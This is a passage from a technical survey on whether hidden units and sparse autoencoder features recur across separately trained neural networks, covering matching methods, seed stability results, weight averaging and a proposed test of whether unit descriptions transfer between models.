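Other measures use less of the information in the table. For each input, neighbor overlap finds the $k$ most similar inputs in each network, then averages the share of these neighbors that the two networks have in common. Stretching the distances between inputs without changing their order does not affect neighbor overlap but can lower CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* ranks such measures by strictness and argues that studies of the same pretrained models reached conflicting conclusions partly because they used different measures.

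Like excess correlation, a similarity score can lead to different conclusions depending on the baseline researchers subtract from it. In one analysis of the LLaMA-1 language models, the trend in CKA with model size changed from 0.68 to −0.85 after researchers corrected for the similarity of randomly paired inputs. They had taken the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the value of that maximum expected by chance also depends on the model. With a fixed layer and the original preprocessing, the corrected trend kept its sign.

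Networks can also be compared by their outputs alone. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next token. These became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again, though the smaller models never completed the last phase. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. Renumbering hidden units doesn't change a network's outputs, so it couldn't remove the remaining differences. The pattern across words also suggests that units for common patterns are more likely to recur than units for rare ones, although the study didn't compare units.

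*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of small language models without matching their parts. Each model has 16 attention heads and no MLP layers. The paper describes each token by how strongly its prediction depends on each head, then maps tokens with similar descriptions close together. Across four seeds, the same kinds of tokens, such as numbers and word endings, appeared in the same parts of the map, but the map doesn't show which head in one model corresponds to which head in another.

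These measures are useful for checking whether two layers are similar enough to make searching for matching units worthwhile, but none of them can identify a particular unit's match.

### Why single units are still special

The universal units of Gurnee and colleagues match individual units in other networks much better than they match the coordinates of a rotated layer. If only whole layers recurred across networks, the two matches would be equally good. Training must therefore favor certain directions, and at least some of them coincide with single units.

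In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that separately trained networks can learn matching units in an idealized classification setting. They assume that a few hidden quantities, called latent variables, determine both the inputs and the labels. A network that minimizes its classification error can usually recover these variables only up to a linear mixture, because the output weights can undo any mixing. Their theorem gives conditions under which each unit encodes exactly one latent variable, so two optimal networks differ only in the order and positive scale of their units. The main conditions are that the latent variables and activations are never negative, that there are exactly as many units as latent variables, and that training favors small activations.

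Suppose, for example, that two latent variables are independent and nonnegative, each with mean 1 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees would require one unit to encode their difference, which a ReLU unit can't do because the difference is sometimes negative. A unit could still encode their sum, scaled to have variance 1. But its mean squared activation would be 3, compared with 2 for a unit that encodes a single variable, so a preference for small activations rules out encoding the sum.

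In simulations with ten seeds, all the networks recovered the latent variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only ReLU networks trained on sparse, nonnegative latent variables also represented each variable with its own unit, and they learned to do so slowly. Their training runs differed by a permutation and a change of scale, which a relabeling method can undo. When Zhou and Klindt allowed negative latent variables, the units matched the variables much less well. Real networks also rarely have exactly one unit per latent variable, so the theorem shows that a one-to-one correspondence is possible, but not that it is common.

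The theory also implies that the most interpretable units should have the closest counterparts in other networks. Zhou and Klindt tested this on trained models with different architectures. They scored each unit's interpretability automatically and compared that score to the unit's highest absolute correlation with any unit in the other model. The relationship was positive in all twelve comparisons among four image models, and weaker among three language models. It was also positive between the brain cells of two macaques that had seen the same 3,200 images, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

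## Sparse autoencoder features across seeds

Many interpretability researchers avoid single hidden units because one unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. Instead, they train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and interpret its features. For an activation vector $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{F}z_i\,d_i .$$

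The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The feature adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while allowing only a few of the $F$ features to be active at once. The widely used TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, and its features are the hidden units. Training usually fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1, which rules out rescaling and leaves only the order of the features undetermined. Matching the features of two autoencoders is therefore a relabeling problem with a single layer. It is easier than matching the units of two language models, because two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model describe the same activations in the same coordinates. We can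 compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### How many features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one MLP layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

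Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Because the one-to-one matching had to give every feature a partner, it paired this one with a feature for characters embedded in longer words, at an average similarity of 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights. For feature $i$ of one autoencoder, the recurrence rate is the share of the other 95 that contain a similar decoder direction:

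$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i,d_j^{(s)}\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr\}.$$

This threshold is demanding. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

The mean recurrence rate was about 0.75, and the distribution of rates peaked at both ends of the range. Depending on the comparison, 45% to 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, meaning that they recurred in at most 5%. Around 40% of the features fell between these two groups.

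The formula uses best-match pairing. When Gerasimov and colleagues used one-to-one matching instead, they got almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two methods. The methods differ mostly on features without a close counterpart, which the threshold excludes anyway.

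In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) repeated the comparison for three dictionary sizes. A dictionary is the full set of an autoencoder's features. Their figures are for gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors and doesn't generate text.

| Source | Model | Number of features | What had to match | Share matched in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
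| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | Decoder | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | Decoder | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | Decoder | 54.5% |

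The share of matched features in the embedding model falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. Each figure comes from only one additional seed. The largest autoencoder also allowed 64 active features instead of 32, which may have lowered its share. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising this limit from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 11.8%. They found no consistent effect of dictionary size. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in one layer of Pythia-160M.

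Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory in which activations are sums of a few "atomic" features, and an autoencoder of limited size learns the most common ones first. Two runs would then learn the same common features but different rare ones. The GPT-2 results fit this, since stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The theory also predicts that larger dictionaries will still contain the common features. For the embedding model, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a match in every larger one.

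More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, so good reconstruction doesn't show that another run would find the same features. On GPT-2, however, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

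Ghosh and colleagues vary the amount of data but probably not the seed. In two of the three matched pairs they list as examples, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders. With at least 16,384 features, that would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights. In one of these pairs, the feature responds to the word "average" in one autoencoder and to mathematical formatting in the other, and the directions are barely similar. The match may only reflect the shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all started from one seed. Agreement among those autoencoders may overstate how well features recur.

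### Unstable features in a subspace that recurs

Failing to find a feature again with another seed would matter less if the autoencoder hardly used it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting the activations of randomly chosen features to zero. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are less active. Removing the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones damaged it much more. The result was similar when they put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. These are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare cases could still look unimportant.

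Stable and unstable features also respond to different patterns in text. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and descriptions of unstable features often referred to spelling, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words." The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

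Unstable features rarely recur individually, but together they occupy similar regions of the activation space in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions along which one autoencoder's unstable features vary also accurately describe the unstable features of other autoencoders. They conclude that different runs often learn different bases for the same subspace, where a basis is a set of directions whose weighted sums produce every vector in the subspace.

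Three features are enough to show what this means for relabeling. Suppose that the decoder directions from two runs, in suitable coordinates, are:

| Feature | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

Sets A and B are bases of the same three-dimensional space. But the cosine similarity between any feature in A and any feature in B is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no feature in A recurs in B at the threshold of 0.7. Two one-to-one matchings also tie for the highest total similarity. No permutation can turn B into A, because it only reorders the directions in B.

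Sparsity often determines which basis training favors. If the data usually contain only one of the features in A at a time, run B needs all three of its features to describe what run A describes with one, so training should favor A. The basis is undetermined only when the data don't clearly favor one.

To check that this could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 features generic directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. They recovered the features in the plane poorly, and those features recurred only about 25% of the time. However, the subspace the autoencoders learned for them was clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

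A classical condition for uniqueness explains why the plane causes problems. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If every data point combines at most $m$ features and the spark is greater than $2m$, each data point has only one such description. With eight features per data point, the spark would have to exceed 16, but the artificial dictionary has a spark of at most 3 because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

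Peng and colleagues prove a related theorem. If no small group of atomic directions is close to linearly dependent, and the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations, any equally economical dictionary that describes the data exactly contains the same directions in a different order, so relabeling would be enough to match the two. The high match rates for small dictionaries and the stable half of the GPT-2 features suggest that something like this holds for many features, though clearly not for all.

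The artificial data also show that an unstable feature may correspond to something real, since all 20 features in the plane existed and the autoencoders failed to isolate them. For GPT-2, nobody knows the true features, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way. The recurring subspace is also large. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. We therefore learn little about what a feature does from knowing that it lies in this subspace.

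Analysts of factor models solve a similar problem by rotating each posterior draw of the loadings with varimax before matching its columns. In a sparse autoencoder, the limit on active features already removes much of the freedom to rotate the basis that varimax would remove. Where that limit doesn't determine the basis, choosing a rotation would require another criterion, and different criteria could give different features. Without a good reason to prefer one criterion, researchers can compare the subspaces but can't apply a single feature's description to another run.

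### Making runs learn the same features

Several groups have changed the training so that separate runs learn the same features. These changes resemble identifiability constraints in mixture models, such as sorting the means. Unlike sorting, which leaves the fitted density unchanged, constraining an autoencoder usually changes which features it learns.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds, adding a penalty on squared weights. Among live features (those that training had not effectively switched off), the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from less than 2% without the penalty to about 35% with it.

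But the penalty killed about 90% of the features. In one setting, only 1,699 survived. Of those, 35%, or about 600, were shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features rose far less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary autoencoder of that size for comparison. The closest equivalent in mixture models is a prior that empties spare components so that the analyst can relabel the rest. This works well if the emptied components are spare, but the experiments don't establish that the dead features were.

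Wang and colleagues imposed an order on the features. Their ordered autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from its first feature alone, from its first two, and so on, by minimizing

$$\sum_{\ell}p(\ell)\,\Bigl\|h-\sum_{i\le \ell}z_i d_i\Bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight of each length. The most useful features should therefore come first in every run.

They present a theorem that this recovers the true features in order of frequency, assuming the spark condition holds and activations are never negative. The proof doesn't justify the order, because the loss depends on the size of the activations as well as their frequency. Suppose one feature is active in 90% of the data with size 0.1, and a perpendicular one is active in the other 10% with size 1. Leaving out the common feature adds an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while leaving out the rare one adds 0.1,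 so the rare feature is recovered first. Two features of nearly equal importance could also swap order between runs, much like mixture components with similar means.

On artificial data with 100 known features, the ordered autoencoder raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, the order of the features was much more consistent across seeds than in related methods that order only a few large groups. The early features were also more similar across seeds, but the later ones were less similar, and the average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that imposing the wrong order can suppress other equally valid bases.

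*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) anchors the features to the data by requiring every decoder direction to be a weighted average of actual activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small deviations. Sen and colleagues used a similar idea when they fixed the unobserved inputs of a few observations as anchors.

For ordinary TopK autoencoders on the image model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched features from different seeds. They read this as half the concepts recurring and half being new, but the average would be the same if every feature had a match with a similarity of 0.5. They report that anchoring made the features considerably more stable without worsening the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues tried anchoring on text and couldn't get a competitive reconstruction, so it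 may suit some kinds of data better than others.

Another approach combines the features of several ordinary runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had fewer unstable features. This method resembles clustering pooled mixture components. It selects features by their agreement across independent runs, but it requires training several autoencoders. During the further training, some features drifted toward directions that recur less often, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

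### Dictionaries shared by several models

Crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders learn one dictionary for several models. Each feature has a single activation $z_i$ but a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat h^{A}=b^{A}+\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad \hat h^{B}=b^{B}+\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{B}.$$

A crosscoder computes the feature activations $z$ from all the models together. A universal sparse autoencoder computes them from one model at a time and uses them to reconstruct the activations of every model. In both methods, a feature has the same index in every model, so nobody has to match features afterward. The models can have different numbers of hidden units because their decoder directions never have to be compared.

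However, a common number doesn't guarantee a common feature. If only model A represents some concept, the dictionary can still give it a number, with a direction close to zero for model B. The dictionary may also merge one concept from A with a different concept from B if they usually occur in the same texts, because training favors fewer active features. Peng and colleagues found such mergers within a single model. In their 4,096-feature autoencoder, one feature covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate features in a dictionary of 131,072. A joint dictionary also starts from random weights, so training it again may not produce the same features.

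Mutual Feature Regularization, which Jedryszek and Crook describe briefly, trains several autoencoders in parallel and encourages their features to become similar, on the reasoning that features found in several runs are more likely to be real. But once training rewards agreement, the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the features are real.

Autoencoders that kept the same starting weights throughout training would agree perfectly, but they would have learned nothing. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they trained their ordered autoencoder on two different text collections from the same starting weights. The order of the features agreed almost perfectly, apparently in part because the later features had hardly changed during training.

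As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable across seeds, although many still received convincing automatic descriptions. The recurrence they found in the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on what that model had learned. If constrained or joint dictionaries showed the same high agreement on untrained models as on trained ones, the dictionaries' training method would be the more likely cause of that agreement.

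## Whether matched units do the same job

Two units can have closely matching weights or activations and still do different jobs, so researchers have to intervene to test whether their functions match. Most studies average the weights of two matched networks, which changes every unit at once, and check how well the result performs. Removing units is a more direct test, but studies that apply it to units matched across networks are harder to find.

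### Averaging matched networks

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that averaging two separately trained networks usually fails because their hidden units are numbered arbitrarily. They proposed that if the networks are wide enough, some renumbering of the units almost always removes the loss barrier on the straight line between their weights.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates weaker and stronger versions of this idea. In the weak version, some permutation connects each pair of networks. In the strong version, each network has a single numbering that connects it to all the others. Relabeling needs the strong version, because component 2 has to mean the same thing in every draw. According to the paper, earlier experiments support only the weak version. As evidence for the strong one, it shows that matching two networks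 to an unrelated third network lowers the barrier between them, and that this effect grows with width. The paper also reports single permutations that connect two networks at every corresponding stage of training.

Ainsworth and colleagues provided much of the early evidence in 2022. For small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, all three of their matching methods removed the barrier. For ResNet20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it only when the layers were 32 times their usual width. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Where a barrier remained, either the algorithm had missed a good permutation or none existed. Checking every permutation to find out is impossible, because a ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ of them.

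Matching also helped when the training data differed. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one ResNet20 mostly on the first 50 categories of CIFAR-100 and another mostly on the other 50. The average of the matched networks had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

Some of the remaining barrier has nothing to do with finding the right partners. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that the units of an averaged network vary too little from input to input. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the weighted sums that two matched first-layer units compute before the nonlinear function. If they have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the averaged unit has variance

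$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{X_A+X_B}{2}\right)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}(X_A).$$

Matched units typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them kept only 70% of the variance. If every layer lost 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the last activations were almost the same for every input.

Jordan and colleagues correct this by rescaling and shifting each averaged unit so that its mean and standard deviation are halfway between those of the two original units. For matched ResNet50s on ImageNet, the correction reduced the barrier from 76 percentage points to 20. It doesn't change which units are paired, so a barrier can fall by almost three quarters without better matching. A correlation of 0.4 means that a unit linearly predicts only 16% of its partner's variance. Two networks can therefore average fairly well even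 if most of their matched units resemble each other only loosely.

### Transformers

Renumbering units isn't enough to match transformers, because the residual stream can also rotate. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) matched small image transformers and two small language models modeled on GPT-2, all with six layers. They permuted the hidden units and attention heads and rotated the residual stream. Their best method starts from weight matching, then adjusts the permutations and the rotation by gradient descent to lower the averaged network's error. *BUMP* (2026) credits them with the first demonstration that separately trained transformers can be joined by a straight low-loss path.

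The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Matching method | Image models, CIFAR-10 | Image models, CIFAR-100 | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

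The language models' barrier of 0.41 is low but not negligible. It means the averaged model gives the correct next token about two thirds of the probability that the original models typically give it.

Theus and colleagues compared the learned solution with its starting point and found that the permutations of hidden units and heads had hardly changed. The barrier fell from 1.57 to 0.41, mainly because of a better rotation of the residual stream. The correction by Jordan and colleagues also lowered the barrier sharply while leaving hidden units matched to essentially the same partners.

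### Low barriers without the right partners

Very wide networks don't need matching. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged separately trained networks that were 16 or 32 times as wide as usual, with and without weight matching. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the averaged network lost compared with the originals.

| Network and data | Without matching | With weight matching |
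|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied considerably between pairs of networks, so they don't establish that matching makes the average worse. But the averaged networks also stayed accurate when Ito and colleagues first shuffled the units at random, so at these widths a low barrier is compatible with almost any pairing. This weakens the best-known success of weight matching, because Ainsworth and colleagues needed a ResNet20 of the same width to remove the barrier.

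Ito and colleagues explain the result by showing that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble that combines the two original networks' outputs. Each network's weights respond mainly to activations from the same network, and Ryum and Kang later found the same in Bayesian networks. When training used a weaker penalty on the weights, the averaged networks no longer worked. In narrower networks, where averaging fails without matching, a lower barrier is better evidence that the matching found a real correspondence between units.

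However, the matching may not have found individual units that correspond. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that weight matching removed most of the loss barrier between two networks, but reduced the distance between their weights by only about 7% for two kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier and by 18% to 20% for two simpler networks.

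To explain this, they split each weight matrix into components. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output, with a strength called a singular value. Weight matching mainly aligned the strongest components, which also carry most of the signal because the inputs tend to lie along their input directions.

Suppose a layer has one component of strength 10 and 300 components of strength 1. If two networks share none of these components, the squared distance between their weight matrices is 2 × (100 + 300) = 800. If they share only the strong one, the squared distance is 2 × 300 = 600, so the distance itself is only 13% smaller. Yet two layers that share the strong component produce nearly the same output for inputs that lie mostly along it.

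A strong component usually involves many units, so aligning it across two networks doesn't determine which individual units match. If four units contribute equally to its output direction, all 24 ways of pairing them with the four corresponding units in another network align that direction equally well.

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai also tested a method that searches directly for a permutation with a low barrier. For ResNet20s, the barrier was 0.12 with this method and 0.17 with weight matching. Weight matching reduced the distance between the networks from 711 to 661, while the direct search left it at 711 and barely aligned the strong components. The two methods must therefore have paired many units differently. Where they disagree about a unit, at most one can have found its true one-to-one partner, yet both methods produced low barriers.

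Adding a third network helped distinguish the methods. Matching networks B and C separately to network A produced a lower barrier between B and C with weight matching than with the direct search. This is a stricter test of consistent numbering because the program never compared B with C. But it still measures the performance of whole networks, which might pass with only their strong components aligned.

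### Removing units that recur

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tests single units more directly. It follows five GPT-2 models at 25%, 50% and 75% of their training and calls a unit universal if its excess correlation with a unit in another model is above 0.5. The share of universal units rose from 4.74% to 5.71%. This share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

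Universal units were most persistent in layers 10 and 11, where over 90% were still universal at later checkpoints, and least persistent in the middle layers. A unit counts as persistent if it has a close counterpart at both checkpoints, even if that counterpart is a different unit each time.

Switching off universal units did the most damage in the first layer. Switching off all the other units had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 95% of its MLP units, which is surprising enough that the result should be replicated. Tigges and colleagues switched off most of a model's activations with little damage, but they kept the strongest activations rather than a fixed set of units.

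Universal units usually have larger weights, so the comparison also doesn't show that they matter because they recur. A fair control group would contain the same number of non-universal units from the same layers, with similar weights and activations.

Even with a perfect control group, this experiment would only show that the units are important, not that matched units do the same job. Removing a unit from one model might make its predictions of dates worse, while removing the matched unit from another model might make that model's predictions of names worse by the same amount. To detect the difference, researchers would have to compare which predictions change.

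*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a better control group, though for sparse autoencoder features instead of hidden units. It compared Ming-flash-omni-2.0, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni, three models that process video, audio and text. The models received episodes of the sitcom *Friends* that four people had watched in a brain scanner. From each model, Zhang and colleagues selected 184 to 190 features whose activations aligned with the brain responses, then matched them one-to-one between models. The matched features had average absolute correlations of 0.51 to 0.53 across 13,383 time points.

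To check for chance agreement, they shifted one model's activations in time, wrapping the end around to the beginning. Each feature kept its own pattern of activity but no longer lined up with the other model's features. The highest average correlation from any shift was about 0.04, so coincidence can't explain the result.

A common cause might still explain the correlations between matched features. All the features came from models processing the same episodes, and Zhang and colleagues had selected them because they tracked the same brain responses. A feature for speech and a feature for faces would correlate if people on screen were usually talking, even though the two features do different jobs. Comparing each feature's correlation with its best match to its correlation with its second-best match would show how specific the matches are.

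For the removal test, Zhang and colleagues set the most brain-aligned features to zero, between 98 and 115 per model, fewer than they had matched. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other features with similar activity. In Qwen3-Omni, removing the brain-aligned features lowered accuracy on OmniBench, a set of multimodal questions, from 61.3% to 51.7%. This drop was 9.1 percentage points larger than the drop from removing the control features. Across five sets of questions, the difference was 1.7 points. In the other two models, it was close to zero.

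The experiment suggests that correlated features can matter much more to one model than to another. If the features had the same function in all three models, we might expect removing them to cause similar losses. However, other features may have compensated in two of the models, and the experiment removed whole groups of features rather than matched pairs.

### Tracking changes in training data

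Aligned weights can be informative even if some hidden units are matched incorrectly. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) used them to find when a stream of training data had changed. Guan divided Reddit posts, labeled by type of misinformation, into 35 periods of 60 days, and Yelp reviews into 56 periods of 90 days, then trained ten small networks from different seeds for each period and matched their hidden units to a centroid. In a plot of the weights, the networks grouped by seed before alignment and by period afterward.

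Guan then summarized each network's weights in three numbers, averaged them over the ten seeds, and fitted a hidden Markov model to divide the timeline into stretches with similar weights. This gave 11 stretches for Reddit and 15 for Yelp. If these stretches reflect real changes in the data, a network should do better on other periods from its own stretch than on periods outside it. The first row of the table gives this advantage as a difference in F1 score, and the other rows show the effect of several controls.

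| Comparison | Reddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches found from the weights | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Same, comparing only periods equally far apart | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Same, also adjusting for the mix of labels | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Stretches of equal length, chosen without the weights | 0.104 | 0.017 |

Much of the original advantage arises because periods in the same stretch are close in time. A smaller advantage remained after Guan adjusted for time and for how often each label occurred. But using the weights to place the boundaries worked only slightly better than cutting the timeline into equal parts. Differences in the mix of labels also predicted performance better than distances between the aligned weights did.

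The plots suggest that alignment removed enough of the arbitrary numbering to make weights comparable across seeds, but they provide little evidence about individual units. The three numbers capture only about 11% of the variation in the weights, and a change shared by many units could remain visible even if a matching algorithm matched some of those units incorrectly. Guan also notes that the alignment doesn't correct for the rescaling of ReLU units, which may distort the distances.

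### Testing a description on a matched unit

None of these studies takes the description of a unit in one network, applies it to the matched unit in another, and scores the result. They also don't test whether a matched unit can take its partner's place in an explanation of a circuit. The five GPT-2 models are publicly available, so researchers could run both tests without training new models.

The matching method must be able to leave units unmatched, and researchers can use the rotated layers of Gurnee and colleagues to set the minimum similarity for a match. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.6, 900 units in model A have a partner in model B, but only 45 would have one in a rotated version of B. Then roughly 5% of the accepted matches could arise without any correspondence between individual units. Researchers could choose an acceptable percentage in advance and raise the threshold until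 the estimate falls to that level.

They could then test descriptions as follows:

1. Write a description of each accepted unit in model A, using only model A's activations.
2. Have a language model use the description to predict the activations of the partner in model B, on texts that played no part in the matching or in writing the description.
3. Score these predictions, and score the same description on the original unit in model A.
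4. For a chance baseline, score the description on other accepted units in the same layer of model B that are active about as often and as strongly as the partner.

If $s_{\text{partner}}$, $s_{\text{own}}$ and $s_{\text{chance}}$ are the three scores, the share of the description's value that carries over is

$$\frac{s_{\text{partner}}-s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{own}}-s_{\text{chance}}}.$$

For example, with hypothetical scores of 0.45 and 0.60 and a chance baseline of 0.10, the description keeps 0.35/0.50, or 70%, of its value. Without subtracting the baseline, it would seem to keep 75%. The difference would be larger for vague descriptions, such as "common words," which fit many units fairly well.

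Two matched units can fit the same description but affect their models' predictions differently. To test this, researchers could remove the unit from model A and record how the probability of the correct next token changes at each position in a set of new texts. They would do the same for its partner in model B and correlate the two lists of changes. Because the changes are measured on the same tokens in both models, the comparison doesn't require aligning their residual streams. The chance baseline would again use other units from the same layer, this time ones whose removal has a similar total effect.

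A correct match could fail a removal test if model B has split the unit into several, so researchers have to remove all the pieces together. It could also fail if other units take over when one is removed, so it would help to increase the unit's activation as well as remove it.

The results should include the share of units without an accepted match. If a method leaves 99% of units unmatched, the descriptions of the other 1% might all carry over perfectly, but the method would rarely help someone who has interpreted a particular unit and wants to find its counterpart in another model.
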